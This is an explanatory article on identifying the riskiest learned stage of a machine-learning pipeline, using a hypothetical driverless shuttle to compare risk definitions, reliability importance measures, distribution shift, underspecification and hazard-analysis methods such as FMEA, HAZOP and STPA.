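# How to find the riskiest learned stage of a machine-learning pipeline and choose what to do about it

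## What makes one stage of a pipeline the riskiest?

Many systems that use machine learning are pipelines, which are chains of components called stages. Each stage takes an input and passes on an output. In a driverless vehicle, for example, one stage finds the people and cars in the sensor data, the next forecasts where each of them will go, and another picks a path that avoids them. A stage is upstream of later stages and downstream of earlier ones. Teams trying to make a pipeline safer seldom have the time or money to work on every stage at once, so they have to decide which one carries the most risk. The answer depends on what they mean by risk, and the stage with the worst test scores may not be the riskiest.

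### Learned stages and rule-based stages

Engineers fit a learned stage to examples, whereas they write explicit instructions for a rule-based stage. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares a pipeline of each kind. The learned pipeline, from earlier research by Nushi and colleagues, writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists the objects that are probably in the picture, each with a confidence score. A language model turns the list into 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker compares them with the picture and picks one. In the rule-based pipeline, which prepares a tax return, one component computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the document.

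An accountant could check every step of the tax program. The deductions component produces either the right or the wrong number for the income figure it receives, and if its number is wrong only because that figure was wrong, the error came from an earlier component. Nobody can check a caption that way, because no document states which captions are correct. People trained the captioning stage on examples because they could not write such a document. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same distinction between traditional components, which have a written functional specification, and learned components, whose specification is their set of training examples.

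A stage's job does not determine whether it is learned. In the typical driverless-vehicle design that the National Academies describe, eight vision components feed the rest of the system, and the planner further down may be learned or use traditional path-planning techniques. A pipeline can also have many learned stages. Kästner and colleagues reproduce a 2020 count of 18 models in Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

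### The running chain and the development process

"Pipeline" here means the chain of stages that runs while the vehicle is on the street. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for the steps that produce a learned stage, from collecting and labelling data to training, testing and release, but "development process" is a clearer name for those.

The two are connected, because many faults of a learned stage begin in development. The training data may have gaps. Learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones. Models also pick up cues that happen to accompany the right answer. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. People who label images sometimes omit the box around an object or misplace it.

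*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software systems, gives the example of a train whose obstacle detector has an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. The cause may be a shortage of wheelchair users in the training images, but the failures happen on the track, possibly years after those images were assembled. A team looking for the riskiest stage therefore studies the running train, even if the repair turns out to be a change to the data.

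### One missed pedestrian

An imaginary driverless shuttle has four parts. A learned pedestrian detector uses camera images to list people and their positions. A learned motion predictor uses that list to forecast where each person will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses the forecasts to set the steering and speed, following written rules such as how much room to leave a person. The emergency brake works independently of the other three parts, using its own short-range sensor to stop the shuttle when something solid is too close ahead.

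One evening a woman in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van, and the detector leaves her off its list. The predictor has nothing to forecast for her, though its forecasts for everyone else may be perfect. The planner correctly applies its rules to what looks like a clear road and keeps the shuttle at the same speed. Both later stages worked correctly, but neither had any information that could have exposed the detector's error. Avoiding a collision now depends on the brake. If its sensor registers her in time, the shuttle stops abruptly and the passengers lurch, but if the sensor is dirty or she stepped out too close, the shuttle hits her.

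Real vehicles are laid out similarly. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) lists five functions in the robotaxis of the US company Zoox: localization (working out where the vehicle is), perception, prediction, planning and control. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, Zoox's system usually predicts about eight seconds ahead and updates its predictions every tenth of a second before sending them to the planner. Zoox also has a counterpart to the shuttle's brake, a collision checker with its own perception. The Next Web (2026) reports that this checker can veto a path planned by the main system. In *Safety-configuration of Autonomous Bus in Pedestrian Zone*, Jan and Berns (2021) want basic, always-active hardware to be able to brake the vehicle, whatever the perception and mapping algorithms are doing.

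The brake is worth having because of this independence, which is easy to lose. Mud across the front of the shuttle could block the camera and the brake's sensor at the same time. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a fault that disables both a stage and the safeguard meant to catch its failures.

### Failure modes, hazards, harm and risk

A failure mode is a particular way a stage can go wrong. For example, a detector can miss a person or report one who isn't there. *Planning for Mistakes* considers both failure modes in a camera system that controls train doors. If the system misses a person, the closing door can injure them. If it reports a person who isn't there, the train stays in the station. A single error rate for the stage would combine the two failure modes.

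A stage can fail only under very narrow conditions. According to a 2025 recall report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Zoox vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than half a metre per second could, in rare scenarios, lose track of a person lying right beside it and set off again. The report describes the same loss of tracking as highly unlikely in a moving vehicle.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, therefore treats "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard, not as a hazard itself. For the shuttle, one hazard is "the shuttle is too close to a person to stop at its present speed". The detector's miss can cause this, and so can a badly written planner rule. The hazard does not always lead to harm, since the woman may jump back onto the kerb.

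The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. For one stage of a pipeline, the probability depends on how often the stage fails and on the catch rate, which is the share of its failures that later stages or safeguards stop before harm results. The risk of a stage is therefore the harm to expect from its failures, given how often they occur, how many are caught and how severe the rest are.

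A company can also add up such risks for the whole vehicle. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that Zoox does this and compares the total with crash data for human drivers, but cautions that the method is Zoox's own and has no independent certification. A company can use this total to decide whether to put a vehicle on the road, but engineers need it broken down by stage to choose what to repair.

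### Four meanings of "riskiest"

After the shuttle has run for a year, its operator might ask four engineers to name the riskiest stage. They could each give a different answer without making a mistake.

The first engineer counts errors and picks the motion predictor as the riskiest stage. People change direction, so forecasts several seconds ahead are often wrong. Most of these errors cause no harm, because the planner leaves a wide margin and a new forecast soon replaces the bad one.

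Her colleague checks the log of every trip on which the shuttle failed to do what it should, to find the stage at fault. Usually it is the planner, which has no rule for passing a delivery van that blocks the lane, so the shuttle waits behind the van until a staff member comes out to move it. Passengers arrive late, but nobody gets hurt.

A third engineer cares about injuries and names the detector. It misses few people, but a vehicle can hit anyone it misses. Of the four answers, this one is closest to the definition of risk above, but whether the detector is the riskiest stage depends on the figures for failures, catches and injuries.

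The fourth asks which repair would help most and picks the brake. A brake that fails to act never starts a collision, but the brake is the backup for the other three parts, so a better sensor on it would prevent collisions that begin with a missed person, a bad forecast or a bad rule. Politecnico di Milano's lecture slides *Importance Measures* (2025) call a component risk-significant if its failure contributes significantly to the system's risk, and safety-significant if it plays an important role in preventing undesired states. By these definitions, the detector is risk-significant and the brake is safety-significant.

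Reliability engineers have long had separate measures for questions like these. *Importance of Basic Events*, by Haugen and Rausand, defines several of them. In the table below, $Q$ is the probability of an accident and $q$ is the probability that a given stage fails. $Q_{\text{fail}}$ is the probability of an accident if the stage is certain to fail, and $Q_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability if it is certain not to. The table roughly matches the four meanings to these measures, and its last column gives the method a team would use on a real pipeline.

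| "Riskiest" means | Nearest reliability measure | How a team finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the most errors | The failure probability itself, $q$ | Test each stage alone against known correct answers |
| Is most often at fault when the system fails | Criticality importance, $q\,(Q_{\text{fail}} - Q_{\text{ok}})/Q$ | Investigate accidents and trace logged failures back through the chain |
| Does the most harm through its failures | Risk achievement worth, $Q_{\text{fail}}/Q$ (a loose match) | Calculate risk from failure rate, catch rate and severity; fault injection (putting in deliberate errors) helps to measure the catch rate |
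| Would help most if repaired | Improvement potential, $Q - Q_{\text{ok}}$ | Oracle substitution: replace the stage's output with the correct answer and see how much the whole system improves |

Risk achievement worth matches harm only loosely because it measures how much likelier an accident becomes once the stage has failed, but not how often the stage fails or how badly people get hurt. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, recommend it for deciding which features most need reliability assurance and maintenance. They use a companion measure, risk reduction worth ($Q/Q_{\text{ok}}$), to decide what to improve. A shuttle brake that almost never fails would have a very high risk achievement worth. Its inspection should be the last to be skipped, because without the brake every dangerous error upstream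 would reach the street.

Two of the four meanings, criticality importance and improvement potential, rank the stages in the same order when computed for the same kind of failure. Because $Q = q\,Q_{\text{fail}} + (1-q)\,Q_{\text{ok}}$, the product $q\,(Q_{\text{fail}} - Q_{\text{ok}})$ equals $Q - Q_{\text{ok}}$, which is the improvement potential. Criticality importance is that product divided by $Q$, which is the same for every stage. The engineer with the log and the engineer with the repair disagreed because the first was counting late passengers and the second was counting collisions.

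Even when everyone counts the same failures, the two can differ. Improvement potential assumes a repair after which the stage never fails again, and real repairs fall short of that by different amounts. The formulas also assume that the rest of the system stays the same when one stage changes. That is doubtful for learned stages, which can depend on one another's behavior (engineers call this entanglement). In the captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss, the caption for a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard wrongly mentioned a computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who was not in the picture.

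It is also harder to tell which component is at fault than it appears from the log. The same system once produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the ranker had chosen that sentence even though the language model placed it only 108th out of 500. Kästner and colleagues find it hard to blame any single component. The same problem arises with the shuttle when it misses a pedestrian and its brake sensor is dirty, because either part would have prevented the collision if it had worked.

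Sometimes an accident happens even though no stage has failed. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. The legs were expected to produce false signals when they unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. A shuttle could have a similar accident if the detector's documentation states that it does not report people within a metre of the camera, and the planner's rules let the shuttle pull away when the detector's list is empty. Both parts would work as documented, but the shuttle would drive into somebody standing at its bumper. Ranking stages by their failures would not reveal this hazard, so a team also has to start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work back.

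## Why can a learned stage be riskier than a rule-based one?

Engineers who rank the stages of a pipeline by risk often suspect the learned ones first. On the shuttle, they would suspect the pedestrian detector and the motion predictor before the planner. They have good reasons, most of which researchers have quantified. But these reasons concern how a learned stage fails, and its risk also depends on how many of those failures the rest of the system catches.

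### No specification to check against

A single wrong deduction from the tax program is a bug. Kästner and colleagues point out that developers of learned stages, by contrast, expect a model to get some inputs wrong and judge it by the share it gets right, and that they would be happy with 30 per cent for some hard problems.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 street images taken on clear days, then tested them on other clear-day images from the same collection. The most accurate, YOLO11m, found 55 per cent of the people whom human annotators had marked. Some it missed may have been tiny or half hidden, and a more permissive setting would have found more people but also raised more false alarms. As with the captions, there is no document to check against, so nobody can say how many of the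 misses are defects.

The training examples that serve as the specification are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image combined with every possible laser scan. According to the National Academies, safety in the gaps between examples depends on an assumption that an input between two training examples will produce an output between their labels. Engineers have trouble locating these gaps because every image is quite far from every other when measured pixel by pixel, and because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose.

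### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe three causes. First, a vehicle may enter conditions that the training data barely covered. Second, engineers may have trained the model partly in simulation, because dangerous scenarios are hard to film, and real streets differ from simulated ones. Third, the mix of cases may change, which raises the model's error rate if the rare cases, on which it is weakest, become common. Hospitals have this problem when they adopt a system trained on a university hospital's patients but mostly treat rural people or military veterans.

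Mahin and colleagues measured the first kind of shift by testing their five clear-day detectors on images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. At night, the score for detecting people, which combines misses and false alarms, fell by 35 to 49 per cent, depending on the detector. The share of people YOLO11m found fell from 55 to 36 per cent.

The study goes too far in attributing these losses entirely to the conditions, because the bad-weather and night images came from a second collection that differs from the first in more than weather. But the fog images also came from that second collection, and in fog no detector lost more than 3 per cent of its overall score or 13 per cent of its score for people. The change of collection therefore probably explains only a small part of the loss at night.

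*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), an early report on unfinished work, compared day and night images from a single collection. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the system discards detections that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. The detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night with a threshold that had kept misses within 20 per cent on clear days. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20 per cent but let through 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a shuttle braking for all of them would hardly move.

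By contrast, the shuttle planner's rule for how much room to leave a person works the same in the dark as in daylight, as long as the planner receives a correct list of people.

An operator can restrict the shuttle to conditions that its training data covered. A clock is enough to rule out driving at night, but fog is harder to rule out because the component that recognises it may also be a learned stage that makes errors. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog.

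### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training searches for a model $f$ with a low expected error on data like the training data:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution the training data came from, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the output $f(X)$ is when the correct answer is $Y$. The usual test, on examples held back from training, estimates the same quantity, $R_P$. For a large neural network, many different models have almost the same low $R_P$, and neither training nor testing gives a reason to prefer one of them.

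D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a development process underspecified when it could return any of these models. They compare it to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. In machine learning, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which model training produces. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the model's parameters.

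In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers with identical code and data, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test images, the classifiers were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Distribution shift explains the fall in the average, but not why identically trained models got worse by different amounts. The ordinary test scores did not predict which classifiers would do best on the pixelated images.

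Newer models behave similarly. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds, starting from the same parameters and using the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On held-back audiobook recordings, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of other people's speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on the study's main subject, the differences in error rate between groups of speakers.

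These figures come from photographs of objects and from speech, so they don't measure how far two pedestrian detectors would diverge. They do show that a good test score applies only to the conditions of the test. If the shuttle's engineers train two detectors that score the same on daytime images, one may still be much worse at detecting a woman in a dark coat in the evening, and they would have to test for that case to find out. Underspecification also makes it harder to claim that a new model is better than an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical-imaging comparisons to show that variation between training runs means such a claim needs more evidence.

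### Confident errors and silent ones

When the detector misses a person, like the woman in the dark coat, it produces no confidence score that could warn the planner. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) calls these cases "silent failures", and Taylor and colleagues note that a miss leaves no trace while the vehicle is running.

A detector can also be confident and wrong. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) examined a robot that must decide whether to move its camera for a better view of an object. In the most crowded scenes, the object was mostly hidden 88 per cent of the time. In 91 per cent of those cases, the confidence score from the Grounding DINO detector was still above its threshold, and false detections accounted for much of this. A robot that moved its camera only when confidence was low would usually have left it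 in place when the object was mostly hidden.

Engineers try to correct confidence scores through calibration. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 99 per cent of the outputs given a probability of 0.99 are right. The National Academies write that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that this data must closely resemble the data the stage will process in use. Distribution shift can therefore affect calibration too. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models for diagnosing eye disease that differed only in their random seed. The models' calibration was nearly identical on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different on images from a fifth.

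Another defence is a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. It can miss unusual inputs, because a network represents only the features that helped with its training task. If everybody in the training images stood upright, for instance, the network may have learned nothing about posture, and the detector may not flag an image of someone lying in the road.

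### Code review and retraining

A reviewer can read the planner's rules and work out what the shuttle will do when the list of people is empty. The detector has code too, but most of its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted. The National Academies consider it currently impossible to find errors or gaps in coverage by inspecting those numbers.

A code review can find mistakes in a training program, but it can miss large differences between the models that the program produces. The 50 image classifiers had identical code, so a reviewer would have had to approve or reject them all together. Yet on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of classifiers gave different answers for an average of 51 per cent of the pictures. Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour do not yet scale to large networks, so engineers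 depend on tests, which are also limited when failures must be extremely rare.

Retraining a network can also make correct answers wrong, because it can change all of the network's parameters together, including those the correct answers depended on. By contrast, a programmer who gives the planner a new rule for passing delivery vans can usually say which situations the rule affects.

Pairs of the 50 classifiers disagreed on an average of 16 per cent of ordinary test images. A team that replaced one classifier with another would see the same accuracy in its test report. Equal accuracy means the replacement gains as many correct answers as it loses, so at most 8 per cent of the images could go from right to wrong, but those could include very important cases.

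How a team retrains a model affects how much the new version disagrees with the old one. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 larger classifiers that all started from one previously trained model, and pairs of these disagreed about only 6 per cent of the pictures. The larger classifiers were also more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement, so the shared starting point may not be the only reason they disagreed less.

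The same numbers suggest that a second detector may be a poor backup, because it can make many of the same errors as the first. If the errors of two 75.9-per-cent-accurate classifiers were independent, the two would disagree about at least 37 per cent of the pictures. They disagreed about only 16 per cent, so they shared many of their errors. *Planning for Mistakes* also concludes that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

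### When the rule is the greater risk

Written rules also fail, particularly on inputs their writers did not foresee. Kästner and colleagues describe two plug-ins for blogging software, one that replaces the text "[:weather:]" and one that turns ":]" into a smiley face. Each does what its developer intended, but if the smiley plug-in runs first, it changes the end of "[:weather:]" and the weather plug-in can no longer find it. Most real specifications are informal, and many programs have none. An omission in the Mars Polar Lander's written requirements was enough to destroy the spacecraft.

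Ordinary software does not fail at random either. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that a bug causes an error every time the program receives particular inputs, and that independently written versions of a program often fail on many of the same inputs. A planner can therefore fail on certain inputs as consistently as a detector does.

Some tasks have no adequate rule-based alternative. The National Academies know of no clear way to specify what it means for an image to contain a car, and specifying a pedestrian is no easier. They date the breakthrough in image recognition to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet dramatically outperformed all earlier methods on a standard test. Replacing the shuttle's detector with handwritten rules for recognising people would very likely make detection worse. The emergency brake can use simple rules because it does not have to distinguish people from other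 solid objects.

Later stages can also absorb many of a learned stage's errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's detector passes its results to a tracker, which drops an object only after nine misses in a row. A single miss therefore does no harm, but five further misses after the tracker drops the vehicle lead to a crash.

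This could help a great deal if misses were independent. With an invented miss rate of one frame in ten for the stopped vehicle, the probability of nine consecutive misses would be $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses something once is likely to miss it again. A tracker also has no record of anyone the detector has never detected, such as the woman stepping out from behind the van.

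Safeguards that do not depend on the detector avoid both problems. *Planning for Mistakes* describes driverless trains that run on fenced-off track, with platform doors that open only when a train is in the station. Pressure sensors in the train's doors keep the doors from trapping passengers even when the vision model fails.

With safeguards like these, a learned stage that fails often can be less risky than a rule that rarely fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shuttle's detector misses 1,000 people in the shuttle's path each year, and the brake stops the shuttle in time for 999 of them. Suppose a faulty planner rule also sends the shuttle in front of fast cyclists ten times a year, and the brake's short-range sensor never detects them in time. If the injuries are equally severe, the rule carries ten times the risk of the detector.

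### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' 2025 study accepts that machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, but warns of a gap between good performance and the reliability that safety engineers require. Its summary compares an accuracy of 97 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a common requirement of no more than one error in a billion. An accuracy of 97 per cent means three errors in a hundred, which is 30 million times the rate that requirement allows.

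ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph, so it is a poor guide to how often a vehicle will miss a pedestrian. The accuracy figure also comes from a 2019 paper. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, since a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still make a million times too many errors.

The committee traces the shortfall to the statistical basis of machine learning, which gives little weight to rare events and offers no guarantee that a model will perform equally well in every condition it meets. Committee member Thomas Dietterich, quoted in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), describes a difference in outlook behind this: machine-learning researchers have generally worked on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

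The study committee recommends changing both the learned stage and the system around it. Engineers should list the situations a vehicle can meet, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and set stricter error targets where a mistake would do more harm. A learned stage should report its uncertainty, so that a car can slow down and gather more data when it cannot identify something ahead. Because the committee does not expect better learning alone to close the gap, it also recommends safeguards such as radar or laser sensors that still work when camera-based recognition fails. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, calls such protection the most immediate challenge.

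These are an expert committee's judgements about what was known at the end of 2024. The 2026 results on detectors at night support its point that performance is uneven across conditions, but they do not show whether its proposed remedies work.

### The two kinds of stage compared

| | Rule-based stage | Learned stage |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written instructions, which are often informal and can omit cases | A set of training examples, which is always incomplete |
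| Testing | Engineers can usually judge each output right or wrong for its input, and reviewers can read the rules | Engineers measure the share of correct outputs on a sample, and the result may not hold in other conditions |
| Failure behaviour | Repeats the same error on the same input, often where the authors overlooked a case or an interaction | Also repeats its errors, makes more of them on rare or unfamiliar inputs, and may give no warning |
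| Change | An edit affects the cases that the rule covers, and sometimes other components that interact with it | Retraining can affect any case, including ones that used to work |

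## How do teams look for dangerous stages before anything has failed?

Before a new shuttle carries its first passenger, it has no accidents to study, so its engineers have to use the design, the test results for each stage and their own experience to work out how somebody could get hurt. Safety engineers in older industries developed several methods for this. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team works out what would happen if each part of the system failed. In a hazard and operability study, it examines what passes between the parts. In systems-theoretic process analysis, it starts from the accidents it wants to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. The starting point affects which dangers a team finds and whether it can say which stage is the worst.

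### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, needs people from several disciplines. For the shuttle, they would include the engineers who trained the detector, those who wrote the planner's rules and someone who knows the route. They list the stages, then fill in a table with one row for each way a stage can fail, recording the failure's effects, its possible causes and the existing checks that might find it.

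The team then gives every row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity ($S$) is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence ($O$) is how often the team expects the failure to arise. Detection ($D$) is how likely the existing checks are to find the failure in time, and its scale runs backwards: 1 means they almost certainly will, and 10 means they almost certainly won't. The product of the scores is the risk priority number:

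$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Rows with high scores need immediate attention (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, *Introducing the ML FMEA*, 2025). The team changes the design or adds a check, then scores the row again.

Here are two rows for the shuttle's detector, with invented scores.

| Failure mode | Effect | $S$ | $O$ | $D$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person stepping out from behind a van | The shuttle hits the person | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
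| Reports a person who is not there | The shuttle brakes hard and a standing passenger falls | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |

A team that went by the product would deal with the falling passenger before the person in the road. But the scores only put things in order. The product treats a severity of 10 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 5, which nobody has shown to be true, and most people would consider a death far more than twice as bad as a bruise.

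Occurrence scores have the same flaw, but here it has the opposite effect. If each step on the team's occurrence scale stands for a tenfold increase, the false alarms are a hundred times as frequent as the misses, and they might do more harm in total. The order in the table could therefore be right, but the product of the scores isn't evidence that it is. To find out, the team would have to estimate real frequencies and injuries.

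In 2019, two car industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaces the product of the three scores with an action priority. The team still gives the three scores, but it looks up their combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. This corrects the arithmetic, but teams still need judgement because many rows tie with only three levels, and a deadly failure that the team expects to be very rare can still receive a low priority.

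FMEA can also miss failures that share a cause, because a team usually considers one failure at a time. The detection score of 3 for the missed person relies on the emergency brake, and the team scores the brake's own failure as if the detector were working. Neither row covers a common cause, such as mud on both their sensors, so the team has to think of it and give it its own row.

The occurrence score is also harder to choose for a learned stage. The detector may miss people far more often at night than by day, and a single score would hide the difference. Separate rows for day, night and rain are more useful if the team has test results for each condition.

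### An FMEA of the development process

Manufacturers use a variant called process FMEA, in which the rows are the steps of making a product. Schmitt and his co-authors, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, apply it to the steps of developing a learned stage. They call the result the ML FMEA.

One approach divides development into eleven steps. Engineers request data, collect it, ingest it (move it into storage), validate it and preprocess it. They then train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback from its use. For each step, a template lists ways the step can go wrong, possible causes and known countermeasures. A team adapts these to its own project and adds the usual scores.

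The entries can be applied to the shuttle. If engineers take too long to collect the images they requested, the detector may learn from images of the wrong season, so the request should specify season, place, time of day and weather. If they validate the model on images derived from its training data, they will trust it too much, so they should collect a separate set. A model that keeps learning in service could change in ways nobody has tested, so the recommended countermeasure is to switch that learning off.

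Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that most of this is familiar to machine-learning engineers, but they observe that engineers tend to apply these measures when a model performs disappointingly, not as a precaution. They expect the template to serve as a checklist during development and as a list of possible causes after a failure on the road. Another advantage is that safety assessors in many industries already know how to read an FMEA table.

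The paper has no evidence that the method makes a model safer. Schmitt and colleagues write that a proof of concept is still to come and that they plan to publish examples later. Some of the template's countermeasures are also poorly matched to the problems they are paired with. For an unsuitable learning algorithm, the template lists optimising the training settings, which would leave that algorithm in place. For delays in ingesting data, it lists checking the data's quality.

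Even a well-tested ML FMEA would rank the steps that produce a learned stage, not the stages of the running shuttle. A team could use it to find the weak step in producing the detector, but only after deciding that the detector is the stage to worry about.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find out what could go wrong in a plant. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and picks out what matters at each node, such as the flow through a pipe. The team then combines each of these items with guide words from a standard list, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Every combination suggests a way the system could deviate from its design. For each deviation, the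 team looks for causes, dangers and possible countermeasures.

On the shuttle, one thing to examine is the list of people that the detector sends to the motion predictor.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The predictor receives no list | The planner treats the road as clear |
| Less | A person is missing from the list | The shuttle keeps its speed |
| More | The list includes a person who is not there | The shuttle brakes hard |
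| Part of | The list has positions but not the time of the image | The predictor cannot tell how old the positions are |
| Late | The list arrives half a second after the image | The forecasts start from where people used to be |
| Other than | A woman pushing a bicycle appears as a parked bicycle | The predictor expects her to stay still |

A team that considered only the detector's errors could easily overlook the late list, because every entry on it is correct.

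Qi and colleagues argue that HAZOP works well on fairly simple systems but poorly on complex ones that contain learned components. A neural network is hard to divide into nodes with separate functions, and many causes of its errors arise during development, which a diagram of the running system leaves out. They therefore do the analysis at three levels: the whole system, the development process and the inside of the model.

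Qi and colleagues' case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer itself in. A learned detector locates objects in camera images, and a path planner uses their positions. At the level of the whole system, Qi and colleagues applied "no" to the vehicle's action, meaning that the vehicle does nothing. If this happens because the camera sends no data, the current can carry the vehicle off course. They suggest adding acoustic guidance, which does not depend on the camera. The same hazard, an erratic course, came up at several nodes, which they take as a sign that it may occur more often and may deserve priority once the team has also considered severity.

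At the development level, Qi and colleagues apply the guide word "wrong" to labels and find that wrong labels lead to low accuracy. They call this a latent hazard, because a wrong label can harm someone only through the running vehicle. They also add guide words for machine learning, such as "perturbed" for data an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data nobody can label. Inside the model, they examine functions such as extracting features from the image and trace wrong outputs to unsuitable settings.

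A team doesn't always need to go that deep. Qi and colleagues assume that countermeasures are easier at the higher levels, so the team can stop once it has found and dealt with every hazard there. The acoustic guidance is one such countermeasure, since it helps no matter why the camera gives no signal.

Connecting the levels is harder than working through each one. The team needs to know whether a labelling error could send the vehicle off course. Qi and colleagues propose looking for matching guide words, such as "no localisation" at one level and "no action" at another, but they concede that experts choose guide words subjectively and may describe the same cause differently. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect causes, threats and countermeasures, but its figures are only illustrative.

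The case study shows that a team can carry out the three-level analysis. Qi and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so it is unclear how many more hazards the added levels reveal.

### Working back from the accident

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an accident is a loss of control over the system, whether or not a part has failed. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into five steps, all of which can be applied to the shuttle.

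The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here, the loss is an injury to someone outside the shuttle, and the hazard is that the shuttle moves towards a person who is too close for it to stop in time.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The planner commands the motor, brakes and steering, and receives information about the street through the camera, detector and predictor. The emergency brake is a second controller with its own sensor, and a staff member who could stop the shuttle remotely would be a third.

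In the third step, the team asks when each command would be dangerous. STPA has four standard headings for this. The table applies them to the planner's command to pull away from a stop.

| Heading | Example for "pull away" |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The shuttle stays on a tram line while a tram approaches |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The shuttle pulls away while a person is standing at its front bumper |
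| Too early, too late or out of order | The shuttle pulls away before a passenger has finished boarding |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The shuttle keeps accelerating after someone has stepped into the road |

Each entry is an unsafe control action. The team can state the second precisely as "The planner commands the shuttle to pull away while a person is within one metre of the front bumper."

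The fourth step is to work out why this might happen. The detector could miss the person, or its list could arrive late. The list could also be empty, as in the earlier example, because the person is too close to the camera, a case the detector's documentation excludes.

Finally, the team writes a requirement that prevents the unsafe action whatever its cause. For example, the planner must not pull away until a sensor covering the first metre shows that the space is empty. The emergency brake's short-range sensor might do this, but sharing it would make the planner and the brake less independent.

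### The objection to ranking stages

If the shuttle hits the person at the bumper because of that exclusion, no stage has failed, so an FMEA table that lists only single-stage failures would have no row for the accident.

STPA's supporters object to studying components separately mainly for this reason. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, write that older methods were meant to predict accidents from isolated component failures. Many accidents now come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly, because their timing does not match or one makes a wrong assumption about another. Ranking stages can then lead a team to spend its repair money in the wrong place. Even if the shuttle's operator bought a detector that never missed anyone beyond one metre, the person at the bumper would be in as much danger as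 before.

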